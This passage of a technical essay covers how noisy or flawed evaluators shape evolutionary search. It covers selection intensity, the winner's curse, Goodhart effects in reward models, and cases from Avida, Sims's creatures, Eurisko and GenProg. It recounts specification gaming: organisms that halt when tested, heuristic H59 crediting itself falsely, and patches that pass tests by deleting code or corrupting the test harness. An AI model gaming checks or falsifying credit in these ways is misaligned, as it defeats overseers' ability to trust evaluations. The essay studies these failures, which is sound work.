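Here *i* is the selection intensity, the selection differential measured in spreads of the score. Accuracy is the correlation between score and quality, 0.71 in this example. Walsh's table gives intensities of 0.80 for keeping the top half, 1.76 for the top 10 percent and 2.67 for the top 1 percent. Keeping the top 1 percent instead of the top 10 percent thus raises the intensity by only about half. In *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise*, Miller and Goldberg use the same statistics of ranked samples to predict the selection pressure of tournaments. On average, the winner of a tournament of two lies 0.56 spreads above the mean, and the winner of a tournament of ten 1.54 spreads above it.

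### The correlated response

The designers may want something other than the quality that the score measures. In *Selection on Multiple Traits* (2023), Walsh gives the *correlated response*, the change in a trait *y* when selection acts on another trait *x*:

$$CR_y = i\,h_x\,r_A\,\sigma_A(y)$$

Let *x* be the score and *y* the goal. Then $h_x$ is the accuracy of the score, $\sigma_A(y)$ is the spread in what candidates inherit for the goal, and $r_A$ is the correlation between what they inherit for the score and for the goal. If the score differs from the goal only by random error, $r_A$ is 1 and the formula reduces to the ordinary response. If the evaluator omits part of the goal and $r_A$ is 0.6, breeding from the top 10 percent moves the goal by 0.74 instead of 1.24.

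For selection on one trait to change another in the next generation, the traits' inherited values must be correlated. A correlation between measurements isn't enough, because it can come from chance conditions that affect both. In Walsh's example, two traits have heritabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and selection raises the first by 10 and the second by 5 among the chosen parents. The second trait's response in the offspring could be positive, negative or zero, so multiplying its heritability by the parents' increase (0.3 × 5 = 1.5) doesn't reliably predict it. Something similar can happen with robot controllers if easy test rooms produce both high rewards and few collisions. The selected controllers will have fewer recorded collisions, but their offspring may collide as often as controllers did before selection when they are tested in newly assigned rooms.

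The formula also shows when selecting on a proxy improves the goal more than selecting on a direct measurement of it. Suppose the direct measurement is noisy, with an accuracy of 0.5, while a proxy has an accuracy of 0.9 and an inherited correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Per unit of selection intensity, selecting on the proxy moves the goal by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 spreads, while selecting on the direct measurement moves it by 0.5.

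### The winner's curse and repeated tests

The winner of a noisy contest is usually worse than its score suggests, an effect economists call the *winner's curse*. If a search tests 100 candidates once each, and both quality and measurement error have a standard deviation of 1, the best score will be about 3.5 above the mean, but the true quality of the candidate that earned it will be only about 1.8 above the mean.

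The search could instead spend the same 100 tests on fewer candidates and average the results:

| Candidates × tests each | Winner's average score | Winner's true quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 50 × 2 | 2.75 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| 25 × 4 | 2.20 | 1.76 | 0.44 |
| 10 × 10 | 1.61 | 1.47 | 0.15 |

Testing 25 candidates four times each gives almost the same true gain as testing 100 once, and the overestimate is a quarter as large. Repetition helps more when the tests are noisier. With an error spread of 3, the winner's true quality is 1.09 with 25 candidates tested four times and 0.79 with 100 tested once. Designers who only want an unbiased estimate of the winner can test it again and report the new result, because the new error did not affect its selection.

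A lucky score does more damage if it stays on record. Suppose the winner of the 100 keeps its score of 3.5 and is compared with a mutant whose true quality is 2.5. The mutant is better, but it will beat the recorded score in only about one test out of six. *Analyzing Evolutionary Optimization in Noisy Environments* (2013) distinguishes single evaluation, where the algorithm reuses the first score, from re-evaluation, where it tests a candidate again whenever it needs the score. Some neural architecture searches instead remove old candidates regardless of their scores.

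However, testing the parent again in every round can backfire. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (2024) analyzes simple search methods and finds that they tolerate a constant fraction of faulty evaluations much better without re-evaluation. When such a method accepts a candidate with a wrongly high score, a candidate that truly deserves that score is usually only a small change away, so the search soon finds it. Re-evaluation adds the risk that a good parent gets a bad result and is replaced by a worse offspring. This happens often near the best solution, where most offspring are worse. The argument doesn't cover the champion that scored 3.5, which may have no neighbor that deserves that score. Averaging all of a candidate's test results would help in both situations, since one bad result then can't displace a good parent.

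Averaging can't help when even the long-run average scores rank the candidates wrongly. *Analysis of Noisy Evolutionary Optimization When Sampling Fails* (2018) examines cases where averaging fails. Another way to reduce the effect of noise is to use a larger population, because lucky and unlucky errors partly cancel among the many strings that share a pattern. Goldberg, Deb and Clark derive how large a population must be to tell the best building blocks apart in *Genetic Algorithms, Noise, and the Sizing of Populations*. In many problems, most of the noise in a block's score comes from the rest of the string.

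So far every candidate's score has been equally noisy. When the noise differs between candidates, the selection rule can determine which type is favored, as *The Effects of Selection on Noisy Fitness Optimization* points out. For example, half of a large population might be steady candidates with a quality of 1 and an error spread of 1, and the other half erratic candidates with a quality of 0 and an error spread of 3. If the top half become parents, 60 percent of the parents are steady. In the top tenth, however, 85 percent are erratic, and in the top 1 percent nearly all are. Averaging nine tests per candidate raises the steady candidates' share of the top tenth to 59 percent.

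### Selection of the fittest and selection of the luckiest

According to the breeder's equation, a higher selection intensity always produces a larger response. But the equation predicts one generation at a time and takes the spread of quality as given, while over many generations selection itself determines that spread. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (Talyigás, Paparella and colleagues, 2026) found that selection over many generations can be too strong.

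In their model, each of *K* parents produces the same number of newborns, for a total of *N*. A newborn's inherited quality (its genotype) is its parent's quality plus a random mutation effect, and its score (its phenotype) is its own quality plus fresh noise. The *K* newborns with the highest scores become the next parents and pass on their quality but not the noise.

The strength of selection depends on the parameter

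$$\gamma = \frac{\log K}{\log N},$$

so that $K = N^{\gamma}$. A low γ means few parents and strong selection. A second parameter, μ, is the spread of the mutation effects divided by the spread of the noise. For the mathematical analysis they used Laplace distributions, whose tails fall off exponentially. In the limit of a very large population, average quality rises by *v* log *N* per generation, in units of the mutation scale. If *k* is 1/μ rounded down, then

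$$v = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2\gamma}{k\,(2-(k+1)\mu)} & \text{if } \gamma < \gamma_c \\[2ex] 1-\gamma & \text{if } \gamma > \gamma_c \end{cases} \qquad \gamma_c = \frac{k}{k+1}\left(1-\frac{\mu}{2-k\mu}\right).$$

When the noise is three times as large as the mutation effects, μ is 1/3 and the critical value $\gamma_c$ is 1/2. For a million newborns the formulas give:

| Parents | γ | Speed *v* | Does the best newborn become a parent? |
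|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.17 | Almost never |
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Almost never |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Transition |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.33 | Almost always |
| 100,000 | 0.83 | 0.17 | Almost always |

Breeding from the top ten of a million is as slow as breeding from the top hundred thousand. Talyigás and colleagues call the regime "selection of the fittest" when there are more parents than the critical number and "selection of the luckiest" when there are fewer.

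With many parents, the best newborn's quality alone puts it above the cut-off score, so it nearly always survives. Each parent has *N*/*K* offspring, and the best of that many Laplace mutations is about log(*N*/*K*), which equals (1 − γ) log *N*, the speed in the formula. With fewer parents, each has more offspring, so the best of them is better.

With too few parents, the cut-off rises above the quality of even the best newborn, so any newborn needs a lot of luck to pass. Suppose five newborns lie 12 units below the cut-off and 100,000 others lie 22 units below it. With μ = 1/3, each of the five has a 0.9 percent chance of passing, so on average 0.05 of them pass. Each of the others has only a 0.03 percent chance, but there are so many that about 33 pass. There are so few of the best newborns that usually none is lucky enough to pass, and the search loses them generation after generation.

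Strong selection also reduces diversity. Talyigás and colleagues measured diversity by the number of generations back to the most recent common ancestor of two random members. In the luckiest regime, this number is about 1/μ regardless of population size, or three generations in the example. In the fittest regime, it grows in proportion to log *N*. A population recently descended from a few lucky individuals also inherits any defects they carried, as with the hitchhikers on the Royal Road.

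If the number of parents stays fixed while the evaluator becomes more precise, diversity falls to a minimum near the critical line and then rises. Improving a very noisy evaluator may therefore make the population more uniform at first. The diversity estimates come from a related model that is easier to solve, but they broadly agree with the simulations.

Repeated tests raise μ. With Laplace noise, the tail of an average of four tests falls off four times as fast as the tail of a single test, so in the limit μ goes from 1/3 to 4/3. When μ is above 1, the critical line disappears and the fastest search keeps only a few parents. With four tests each, the same budget covers a quarter as many candidates, but this slows the search only slightly because its speed depends on the logarithm of their number.

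The exact values apply only to enormous populations, because the corrections shrink only about as fast as 1/log *N*. The argument for the limit is also partly heuristic, although *K-Branching Random Walk with Noisy Selection* (Desmarais, Schertzer and Talyigás, 2025) rigorously analyzes a similar model and also finds a transition. Simulations with 100,000 newborns showed the peak at intermediate selection for both Laplace and normal distributions. The warning about too few parents carries over to an LLM-driven search with a few hundred candidates, but the number 1/2 does not.

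The model also assumes that reproduction is asexual, that the noise is independent of quality, and that all tails fall off at least exponentially. In the model, mutations are as likely to help as to harm, and quality has no ceiling. Random edits to a program mostly harm it, so the model probably overstates how fast a real search improves.

In a sexual variant, each newborn gets the average of two random parents' qualities plus a mutation. When μ is between 1/2 and 1, an intermediate number of parents is again fastest, although the critical line is more complicated. When μ is below 1/2, the speed is zero on the log *N* scale for any number of parents. Sexual populations were always slower than asexual ones in these calculations, presumably because the offspring of an exceptional parent and an ordinary one inherit only half of the exceptional parent's advantage. Talyigás and colleagues have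 not yet analyzed this variant mathematically. Averaging the parents' qualities is closer to merging model weights than to crossover between programs.

### Errors with heavy tails

Even in the luckiest regime, the population keeps improving. If the errors have *heavy tails*, so that extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution, the most extreme selection may bring no improvement at all. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this while studying reward models, which are networks that score a language model's responses during training. They wrote the reward as *X* + *V*, where *V* is true quality and *X* is error, and considered only responses with a reward of at least *t*. As *t* rises, the average quality of these responses approaches the average of the unselected ones if three conditions hold:

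- *X* and *V* are independent, and *V* has a finite mean.
- *X* is subexponential. This means that the sum of two independent errors exceeds a very high value about twice as often as one error does, because a single extreme error nearly always accounts for the whole sum.
- The tail of *V* is much lighter than that of *X*. The ratio of P(*V* > *t*) to P(*X* > *t*) must go to zero even after multiplication by $t^p$, for some *p* greater than 1.

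The proof divides qualities into four ranges, using a margin *h* that grows slowly with *t*. Nearly all responses have qualities between −*h* and *h*. They need an error of roughly *t* to pass, and the tail of the error distribution is so flat there that slightly better responses have hardly any advantage. Selection therefore leaves the mix of qualities in this range almost unchanged. Responses below −*h* are rare and need an even larger error. Those between *h* and *t* − *h* need both quality and error to be unusually high, which is less probable than one enormous error. Above *t* − *h*, quality is almost enough by itself, but such quality is far rarer than an error of the same size. The average quality of the selected responses is therefore close to the overall average.

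Suppose, for example, that the chance of an error above *x* is 1/*x*³. A candidate with a quality of 2 is then 4.6 times as likely to pass a cut-off of 5 as one with a quality of 0, but only 1.06 times as likely to pass a cut-off of 100. If the errors are instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, the better candidate is about 4,700 times as likely to pass the cut-off of 5, and this ratio grows as the cut-off rises.

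Kwa and colleagues also proved the reverse for errors whose tails fall off faster than any exponential. If quality is independent of the error and has no upper limit, the average quality of the selected responses grows without bound as the cut-off rises. Errors with exponential tails fall between these two cases. For normal quality with a spread of 1 and the Laplace noise of the earlier example, the gain from one round of selection levels off at 1/3 as the cut-off rises.

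Selection doesn't make quality worse than average in any of these cases. It can do so when error and quality are dependent, as with the erratic candidates, which had normally distributed errors but lower quality. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, showed that when error and quality are both normally distributed and quality varies more than error, quality still rises with the score, however error and quality are correlated. But they also constructed a case where low-quality candidates tend to have larger, heavy-tailed errors, and raising the cut-off drives quality down to its minimum. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) describes a case in which expected quality falls without limit, even though the error averages zero at every level of quality.

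Kwa and colleagues tested whether a real evaluator, the reward model Starling 7B-alpha, has heavy-tailed errors. They used it to score 16,000 sequences written by another language model, and the rewards were approximately normal. They also searched directly for text with extreme rewards and found only small gains. These results suggest light tails, but they could not search all possible texts, and a sample of 16,000 could miss a rare bug that produces extreme scores. They also think that error and quality are dependent in practice, which would explain why other researchers have seen quality decline when they optimized too hard against reward models.

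Averaging helps less when the noise is heavy-tailed, because the average of several power-law errors still has a power-law tail with the same exponent. The median of five tests is safer, since it is extreme only if at least three of them are extreme in the same direction. Capping the score also works, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can discard real information. Capping a trading program's rewards, for instance, removes its incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses. Repeating tests or taking the median doesn't help against a repeatable error, which offspring inherit along with the response that caused it.

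## Digital organisms in Avida

Avida is a software platform that Chris Adami, Charles Ofria and others have developed since the 1990s. Its candidates are computer programs that copy themselves, and those that copy faster leave more offspring. In the searches described so far, an algorithm instead sets each candidate's number of offspring based on its score. Biologists and computer scientists have used Avida in hundreds of studies, according to *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration* (2019), mostly to test ideas about natural evolution.

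### How the programs compete

Each program, or organism, is a circular list of instructions that runs on its own virtual processor. The organisms occupy the cells of a grid and compete for space. In the experiments of Mirmomeni and colleagues, a run starts from an ancestor of 100 instructions that can only copy itself. It writes its code into a new program one instruction at a time. Mutations are copying errors. With a small probability set by the researcher, the copying step writes a random instruction instead of the right one.

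The organisms also receive random binary numbers. If an organism's code computes a rewarded function of these numbers, such as AND or NOR, the organism gets more processor time and finishes its next copy sooner. A common setup rewards nine such functions. Nobody calculates a fitness score while the population evolves. Researchers estimate an organism's fitness by running it alone in a separate environment and estimating how fast it produces offspring. This estimate can be wrong if the organism behaves differently there than in the population.

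In a well-known experiment described in Discover (2005), researchers used Avida to study how a complex function evolves. The function, called equals, compares two binary numbers bit by bit, and the shortest version Ofria could write took 19 lines. Organisms evolved that could compute it in 23 of 50 runs, each lasting 16,000 generations. When the researchers removed the rewards for simpler functions, equals did not evolve in any run. Intermediate rewards were therefore necessary here, although they had slowed the search on the Royal Road.

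Later, Ofria repeated the experiment with a limited supply of numbers for each function, so that an organism gained less from a function that many others were already using. Several types of organism then coexisted instead of one taking over, and every run evolved the equals function, in about a fifth of the time. He suspected that the variety caused the improvement. That would fit the Royal Road results, where one family of strings crowded out the rest.

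### A test that favored hidden speed

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects stories from researchers who had seen evolution produce something they didn't expect. In one story, Ofria was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. They can benefit from computing rewarded functions, which speeds up copying, and from robustness, which means that mutations do less harm. To study robustness alone, he tried to stop copying from getting any faster.

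Each time a mutation appeared, the system paused and ran the mutant in an isolated test environment to measure how fast it copied itself. The system deleted any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and kept the others. Replication rates stayed constant for a while, as Ofria expected, but then began to rise.

He discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, while the main population received random ones. Some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received the test's numbers. The test deleted only fast-replicating mutants, so these organisms passed. Back in the main population, they received other numbers and replicated faster than their ancestors.

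The selection here doesn't require the organisms to know anything about the test. Suppose there are four types, with these invented rates of reproduction:

| Type | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed, same behavior in the test | 1 | 1 |
| Normal speed, halts in the test | 1 | 1 |
| Faster, same behavior in the test | 1.5 | 0 |
| Faster, halts in the test | 1.5 | 1.5 |

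If all four types are equally common, halting makes no difference without the test, because organisms that halt and those that don't both average 1.25. With the test, organisms that halt still average 1.25, but the others average only 0.5. The covariance between halting and reproductive success goes from zero to positive, and the share of organisms that halt rises from 50 to 71 percent in one generation. Organisms that halt were presumably very rare at first in Ofria's population. But the test deleted all the fast organisms that didn't halt, so the few that did had no other fast competitors left.

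Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs like those in the main population. This helped, but replication rates kept rising. Organisms used the randomness to compute rewarded functions only some of the time. An organism that computed a function half the time had a 50 percent chance of passing the test.

That is a good trade for a lineage, because the system tested an organism only when a mutation occurred. Say the function would double an organism's speed if it computed it every time, so that computing it half the time makes it 1.5 times as fast on average. Half of such mutants die in the test. But an exact copy of a survivor faces no test, and after ten generations the expected number of descendants per mutant, counting the deleted ones, is 0.5 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 29 times that of an ordinary organism. (This holds while the type is still rare and ignores later mutations.)

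Ofria's final fix was to track replication rates along each lineage and delete, in real time, any organism that replicated faster than its ancestors. He now measured speed in the environment where the organisms competed. An organism could still avoid deletion by replicating more slowly, but then it had no speed advantage to pass on.

Both published versions of the story come from Ofria. In the Discover version, printed 13 years before the collection, the organisms stopped processing numbers when tested, while in the collection they stopped replicating. Either behavior would get a fast mutant through the test. Neither version includes the number of runs, the number of organisms that halted, or the instructions that produced the behavior, so the story is much better evidence that a test can select for hidden traits than of how easily this happens.

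### Survival of the flattest

The research on high mutation rates also led to a controlled experiment, which Claus Wilke, Jia Lan Wang, Ofria, Richard Lenski and Adami published in 2001. They founded two populations from each of 40 ancestors and kept them in identical environments, but gave one population four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the most common organism from the low-mutation population ended up replicating more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart.

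The researchers then had the two organisms in each of these 12 pairs compete directly at a range of mutation rates. In all 12, the faster organism won at low mutation rates and the slower one won at high rates. Caltech, where several of the researchers worked, explained the result with a landscape in which height stands for replication rate. The fast organisms were on high, narrow peaks, where a small step in any direction leads far down. The slow ones were on lower but flatter peaks, so the researchers called the effect "survival of the flattest".

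The reasoning comes from *quasispecies* theory. A quasispecies is a group of related genotypes that keep mutating into one another. Selection favors the group with the highest average replication rate, which need not contain the fastest single genotype. Suppose a fast organism makes 10 copies in the time a slow one makes 6, and call the fraction of copies that work as well as the parent *fidelity*. If fidelity is 0.5 for the fast organism and 0.95 for the slow one, they leave 5 and 5.7 good copies respectively, so the slow one wins. Both may make the same number of copying errors, but most of the slow organism's errors do no harm.

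If mutations strike independently, then multiplying the mutation rate by *m* raises each fidelity to the power *m*. The number of good copies changes like this:

| Mutation rate (*m*) | Fast organism | Slow organism |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| 0.8 | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.4 |

The switch happens when the two are equal, at *m* = ln(10/6) / ln(0.95/0.5), or about 0.8. In the Price equation, the replication rates enter the selection term and the damage to copies enters the second term. The selection term is larger when mutation is rare, but the second term grows as mutation increases, until it outweighs the fast organism's lead.

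This calculation treats every damaged copy as worthless. Harris, in an appendix to his paper on self-designing AIs, works with a smoother landscape where fitness falls off gradually around a peak. Let *F* be the height of the peak and *s* its width. Mutation shifts each of *d* traits by a random amount with standard deviation σ. The population then settles into a cloud around the peak with a variance of *V* in each trait, and its long-run growth factor is

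$$\lambda = F\left(\frac{s^2}{s^2+V}\right)^{d/2}, \qquad V = \frac{\sigma^2+\sigma\sqrt{\sigma^2+4s^2}}{2}.$$

The factor after *F* is the mutation load, which lowers the population's growth because its members are spread out around the peak. Each trait that mutation can disturb contributes another such factor, so the load matters more when there are many traits. For example, with mutations of σ = 0.2 and only one trait, a peak of height 10 and width 1 beats a peak of height 6 and width 3, with growth factors of 9.0 and 5.8. The flatter peak wins from eight traits on, and with ten traits its growth factor is 4.3, against 3.7 for the higher peak. *Mathematical description of continuous time and space replicator-mutator equations* (2024) treats a similar model in continuous time and points out that a population on a very high but sharp peak can even go extinct.

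The effect has support outside Avida. According to *Fluctuating environments*, researchers extended the Avida experiments to phages, viruses that infect bacteria. But robust populations don't always win. *Evolution of Functional Diversification within Quasispecies* describes competitions in another digital system between steep and flat populations with comparable overall replication rates. The steep populations won all but one. In the exception, the mutation rate was close to the steep population's *error threshold*, the rate beyond which a quasispecies loses its genetic information (Tejero, Marín and Montero, 2011, *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*). The mutation rate at which the flat type starts to win also depends on population size, as the title of *Critical Mutation Rate Has an Exponential Dependence on Population Size* indicates.

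The 2001 result is also narrower than its name may suggest. The experimenters chose the 12 pairs for their large differences in speed, and the slower organisms had already spent many generations under a high mutation rate. The experiment shows that such organisms can beat faster ones when mutation is frequent. It doesn't measure how often a search would produce them if it weren't designed to.

A practical difficulty in evolving AI systems is that a score describes one candidate, while that candidate's robustness to mutation appears only in its offspring. *Quasispecies Theory and the Behavior of RNA Viruses* makes the corresponding point that measuring individual virus variants can misrepresent the fitness of the whole population. If a candidate with a lower score keeps taking over, the scores of its mutated copies may explain why.

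Selection for robustness can also make further improvement harder. In genetic programming, the idle code that protects programs from harmful changes also absorbs useful ones. Lehman and colleagues give another example, in which organisms could evolve their own mutation rate. Researchers expected this to improve the results, but selection reduced the rate to zero. Most mutations are harmful, so a lineage that stops mutating does better for a while but can no longer adapt.

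### Creatures that exploited the simulator

In Ofria's first experiment, selection acted on a difference between the test environment and the real one. Engineers who evolve bodies or controllers in a physics simulator have the same problem, because the simulator only approximates real physics. Several stories in the collection describe creatures that benefited from a simulator's errors.

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks that drove their joints. He scored walking by a creature's average speed during ten simulated seconds. This produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them somersaulting to travel farther. The physics worked correctly, but the score didn't specify how a creature should move. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before he began measuring.

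Sims's swimming creatures, however, exploited an actual error in the simulator. It advanced in small time steps using Euler integration, a simple method that extrapolates each step from the motion at its start. This works well for slow movements, but the errors can add up for fast ones. Creatures evolved that twitched small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors gave them free energy that drove them through the water at impossible speeds. In the jumping experiments, a bug in the collision code threw a creature into the air when two corners of its body touched in a certain way. After Sims corrected these errors, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

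Nick Cheney and colleagues had a similar problem with soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used larger time steps for robots with fewer cells. Selection favored robots of only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected the contact, and it then pushed them out with a strong upward force that made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. A candidate's body determined how accurately the evaluator tested it, so selection could favor bodies that were tested inaccurately. The team raised the minimum size, added damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

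Fixing one flaw in a fitness function sometimes creates another. Peter Krcah first scored jumping creatures by the greatest height of their center of gravity, and some runs produced tall towers that stood still. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Some creatures evolved a long pole with a heavy head. They toppled over, swinging the foot of the pole into the air, and scored almost ten times as high as before without jumping. Krcah noticed the trick only when he looked at how they moved, because the scores alone looked like a great success.

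### What the stories can and can't show

One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. A case can also show how it happens if the researcher found the cause and fixing it stopped the behavior, as with Sims's swimmers. Some cases show how an exploit spreads through a population. In one program-repair experiment, a candidate deleted the files containing the correct answers, which gave its competitors perfect scores as well.

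These anecdotes can't show how often exploits occur. Lehman and colleagues sent a call to mailing lists, received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection. Nobody counted the runs in which nothing strange happened, so the collection would look much the same whether exploits turned up in one run out of ten or one out of ten thousand. Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, and they may well be right, since they have a lot of experience in the field.

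Most such results are never published, which also creates a bias in the other direction. Lehman and colleagues give three reasons. Many researchers consider surprise too subjective for a scientific paper. The strange results were usually irrelevant to the question under study or interfered with studying it. And papers conventionally report the final successful experiment as if it had been the only one, a convention that reviewers often enforce. Readers therefore see the repaired simulator without learning why it needed repair. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised, though the results would still depend on what people remember and choose to report. A log of every run, including each exploit and repair, would give a much better estimate.

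### Eurisko's self-crediting heuristic

An older and much-retold case is Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976 as a program that would discover new concepts and new heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes every concept and heuristic as a unit with labeled slots. One slot, called Worth, holds a numerical rating of the unit's value, and another records who created it. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own* recounts that all the creator slots held Lenat's name at first, but more and more came to hold the name of the heuristic that had produced the unit.

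Eurisko's heuristics were under a form of selection, though it was not a standard evolutionary algorithm, because they produced new heuristics and credit for useful discoveries affected which ones it used again. One of the first heuristics it produced, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999 out of a maximum of 1,000. Lenat's team was excited, investigated, and found that whenever a conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg compare some of Eurisko's heuristics to viruses and note that H59 would have been used more often because of this false credit.

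The record of who had found the conjectures was false, but the conjectures could be good, so better tests of them would not have exposed H59. This kind of exploit is possible wherever a system rewards a candidate for the success of other candidates and lets it write to the record that connects them.

It was also hard to prevent, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could have changed any safeguard that Lenat's team put there. The team finally moved a small part of the code to a protected level. Ofria's last repair in Avida similarly worked only because the organisms could not edit the record of their own ancestry.

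## Program repair by genetic search

The stories from digital evolution show that exploits happen but not how often, whereas researchers have counted them in automatic program repair. In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that their repair system had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in widely used software. Three years later, another group examined the patches and found correct ones for only 2 of the bugs.

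### How GenProg works

Westley Weimer, Stephanie Forrest, Claire Le Goues and colleagues began working on GenProg in 2009. GenProg takes a C program with a bug and a test suite in which at least one test fails because of that bug. The goal is to fix the bug without breaking anything else the program should do. GenProg scores each candidate program by the number of tests it passes, counting the initially failing tests double.

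Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues describe the 2012 version of GenProg in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*. Each genome is a list of edits to the original program. Mutation picks a statement and either deletes it, inserts another statement before it, or replaces it, with equal probability. It is ten times as likely to pick a statement that only failing tests execute as one that passing tests also execute. GenProg copies every inserted or replacement statement from elsewhere in the same program, on the theory that the program probably does the same thing correctly somewhere else. Crossover joins the edit lists of two parents and drops each edit with a probability of one half.

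To save time, GenProg chooses parents by their results on a sample of the tests. It runs the full suite only on candidates with the best possible result on the sample, and stops at the first one that passes everything. The 105 bugs came from eight open-source programs with 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. GenProg had ten runs per bug, each with a population of 40 and at most ten generations. A successful repair took 96 minutes and cost $7.32 on average. The work won a bronze award at the 2012 Humies, a competition for evolutionary computation. SIGEVO's *Scalable Human Competitive Software Repair* summarizes the entry.

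However, this score gives selection little guidance. For most of the bugs, the unpatched program already passed all tests but one. Selection can remove candidates that break something, but the score doesn't show which of the others are closer to a fix. This is nearly the needle-in-a-haystack problem from Altenberg's critique. A later system, RSRepair, replaced the genetic search with random search and reportedly found patches faster.

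### Checking the patches

In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg, RSRepair and AE. They called a patch *plausible* if the patched program produced the right output for every input in the test suite. All the accepted patches should have been plausible, but 304 of GenProg's 414 were not.

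Flaws in the evaluator let bad patches pass. For libtiff, an image-processing library, 73 of the 78 test scripts only checked whether the program ended with exit code 0, which normally signals success, and didn't check the image. For the programming language php, the script that ran the tests was itself a php program. GenProg's test harness ran it on the patched version of php, so a bad patch could change how the script graded it. The harness also ignored the part of the exit status that records a crash, so a patch that broke php badly enough to crash the script passed.

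Qi and colleagues then checked whether the plausible patches were correct. For each patch they judged incorrect, they wrote a new test that exposed the error. Only 5 of the 414 GenProg patches were correct.

| System | Bugs reported fixed | Bugs with a plausible patch | Bugs with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
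| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | – | 27 of 105 | 3 | all |

Most of the plausible patches had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or inserting one `return` or `exit`, even when they looked more complicated. Qi and colleagues therefore built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It deletes a statement, forces an `if` condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early. It tries fewer than 1,700 patches per bug, in a fixed order and without evolution. Kali found correct patches for at least as many bugs as each other system did.

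Some of the deletions made programs insecure or broke basic features. One libtiff bug was a faulty check for integer overflow. The patches removed the check, which brought back an old security hole that let attackers run their own code. Another patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files.

The low numbers are partly due to the benchmark, in which 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes in functionality. But *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015) found a similar result when it tested Java versions of GenProg and Kali, along with a third tool, on a different collection of bugs. Its analysts judged only 8 of 42 plausible patches to be undoubtedly correct, although just one person assessed each patch.

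*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-validate Patch Generation Systems* was originally meant to introduce a new repair algorithm, but became a re-examination of the old ones after feedback from reviewers, according to the summary of Long's talk of the same title.

### Why deletion spreads

In a typical case, one test triggers a bug in a feature that no other test uses. If a patch deletes the feature, the failing test passes and the other tests still pass. The patch gets the same score as a real repair, so the search stops.

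Deletions are also much easier to find than insertions. In the 2012 study, the statements that GenProg could edit had a total weight of 110 on average. A statement that only the failing test executes has a weight of 1, so a mutation picks it with a probability of about 1/110 and deletes it with a probability of about 1/330. To insert a particular statement there, the mutation must also choose that statement to copy. If there are 1,000 to choose from, the probability falls to about 1/330,000. Ten runs of ten generations with 40 candidates make about 4,000 mutations, so this deletion would turn up about 12 times and the insertion about 0.01 times. Short patterns have the same advantage in the schema theorem.

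The other operators can also delete code. Replacing a statement with an irrelevant one removes the original, and inserting a `return` disables everything after it. A correct repair may also have several versions, but for many bugs GenProg could not build any of them. Qi and colleagues cite a study of more than 7,000 changes that programmers made to six open-source projects, which found that only 3 to 17 percent of the changes could have been made entirely from existing lines of code.

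Suppose mutation produces correct patches with probability *c* and wrong ones with probability *w*, and a fraction *a* of the wrong ones pass the tests. If the search is close to random, then

$$\text{share of accepted patches that are correct} = \frac{c}{c + a\,w}.$$

If there is one correct patch for every 100,000 wrong ones, and the tests let through one wrong patch in 1,000, about 1 percent of the accepted patches are correct. Tests ten times as strict raise this to 9 percent. If no candidate patch is correct, stricter tests only reduce the number of wrong patches accepted.

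Qi and colleagues repaired the test harness, added their new tests and repeated the GenProg runs that had produced wrong patches. The first round produced 13 new patches for two bugs, all wrong. After they added a test for each of these bugs, GenProg found no patches. When Poudel and colleagues fixed their evaluator, they could still breed from candidates that had not exploited its flaws, whereas GenProg had few or no such candidates.

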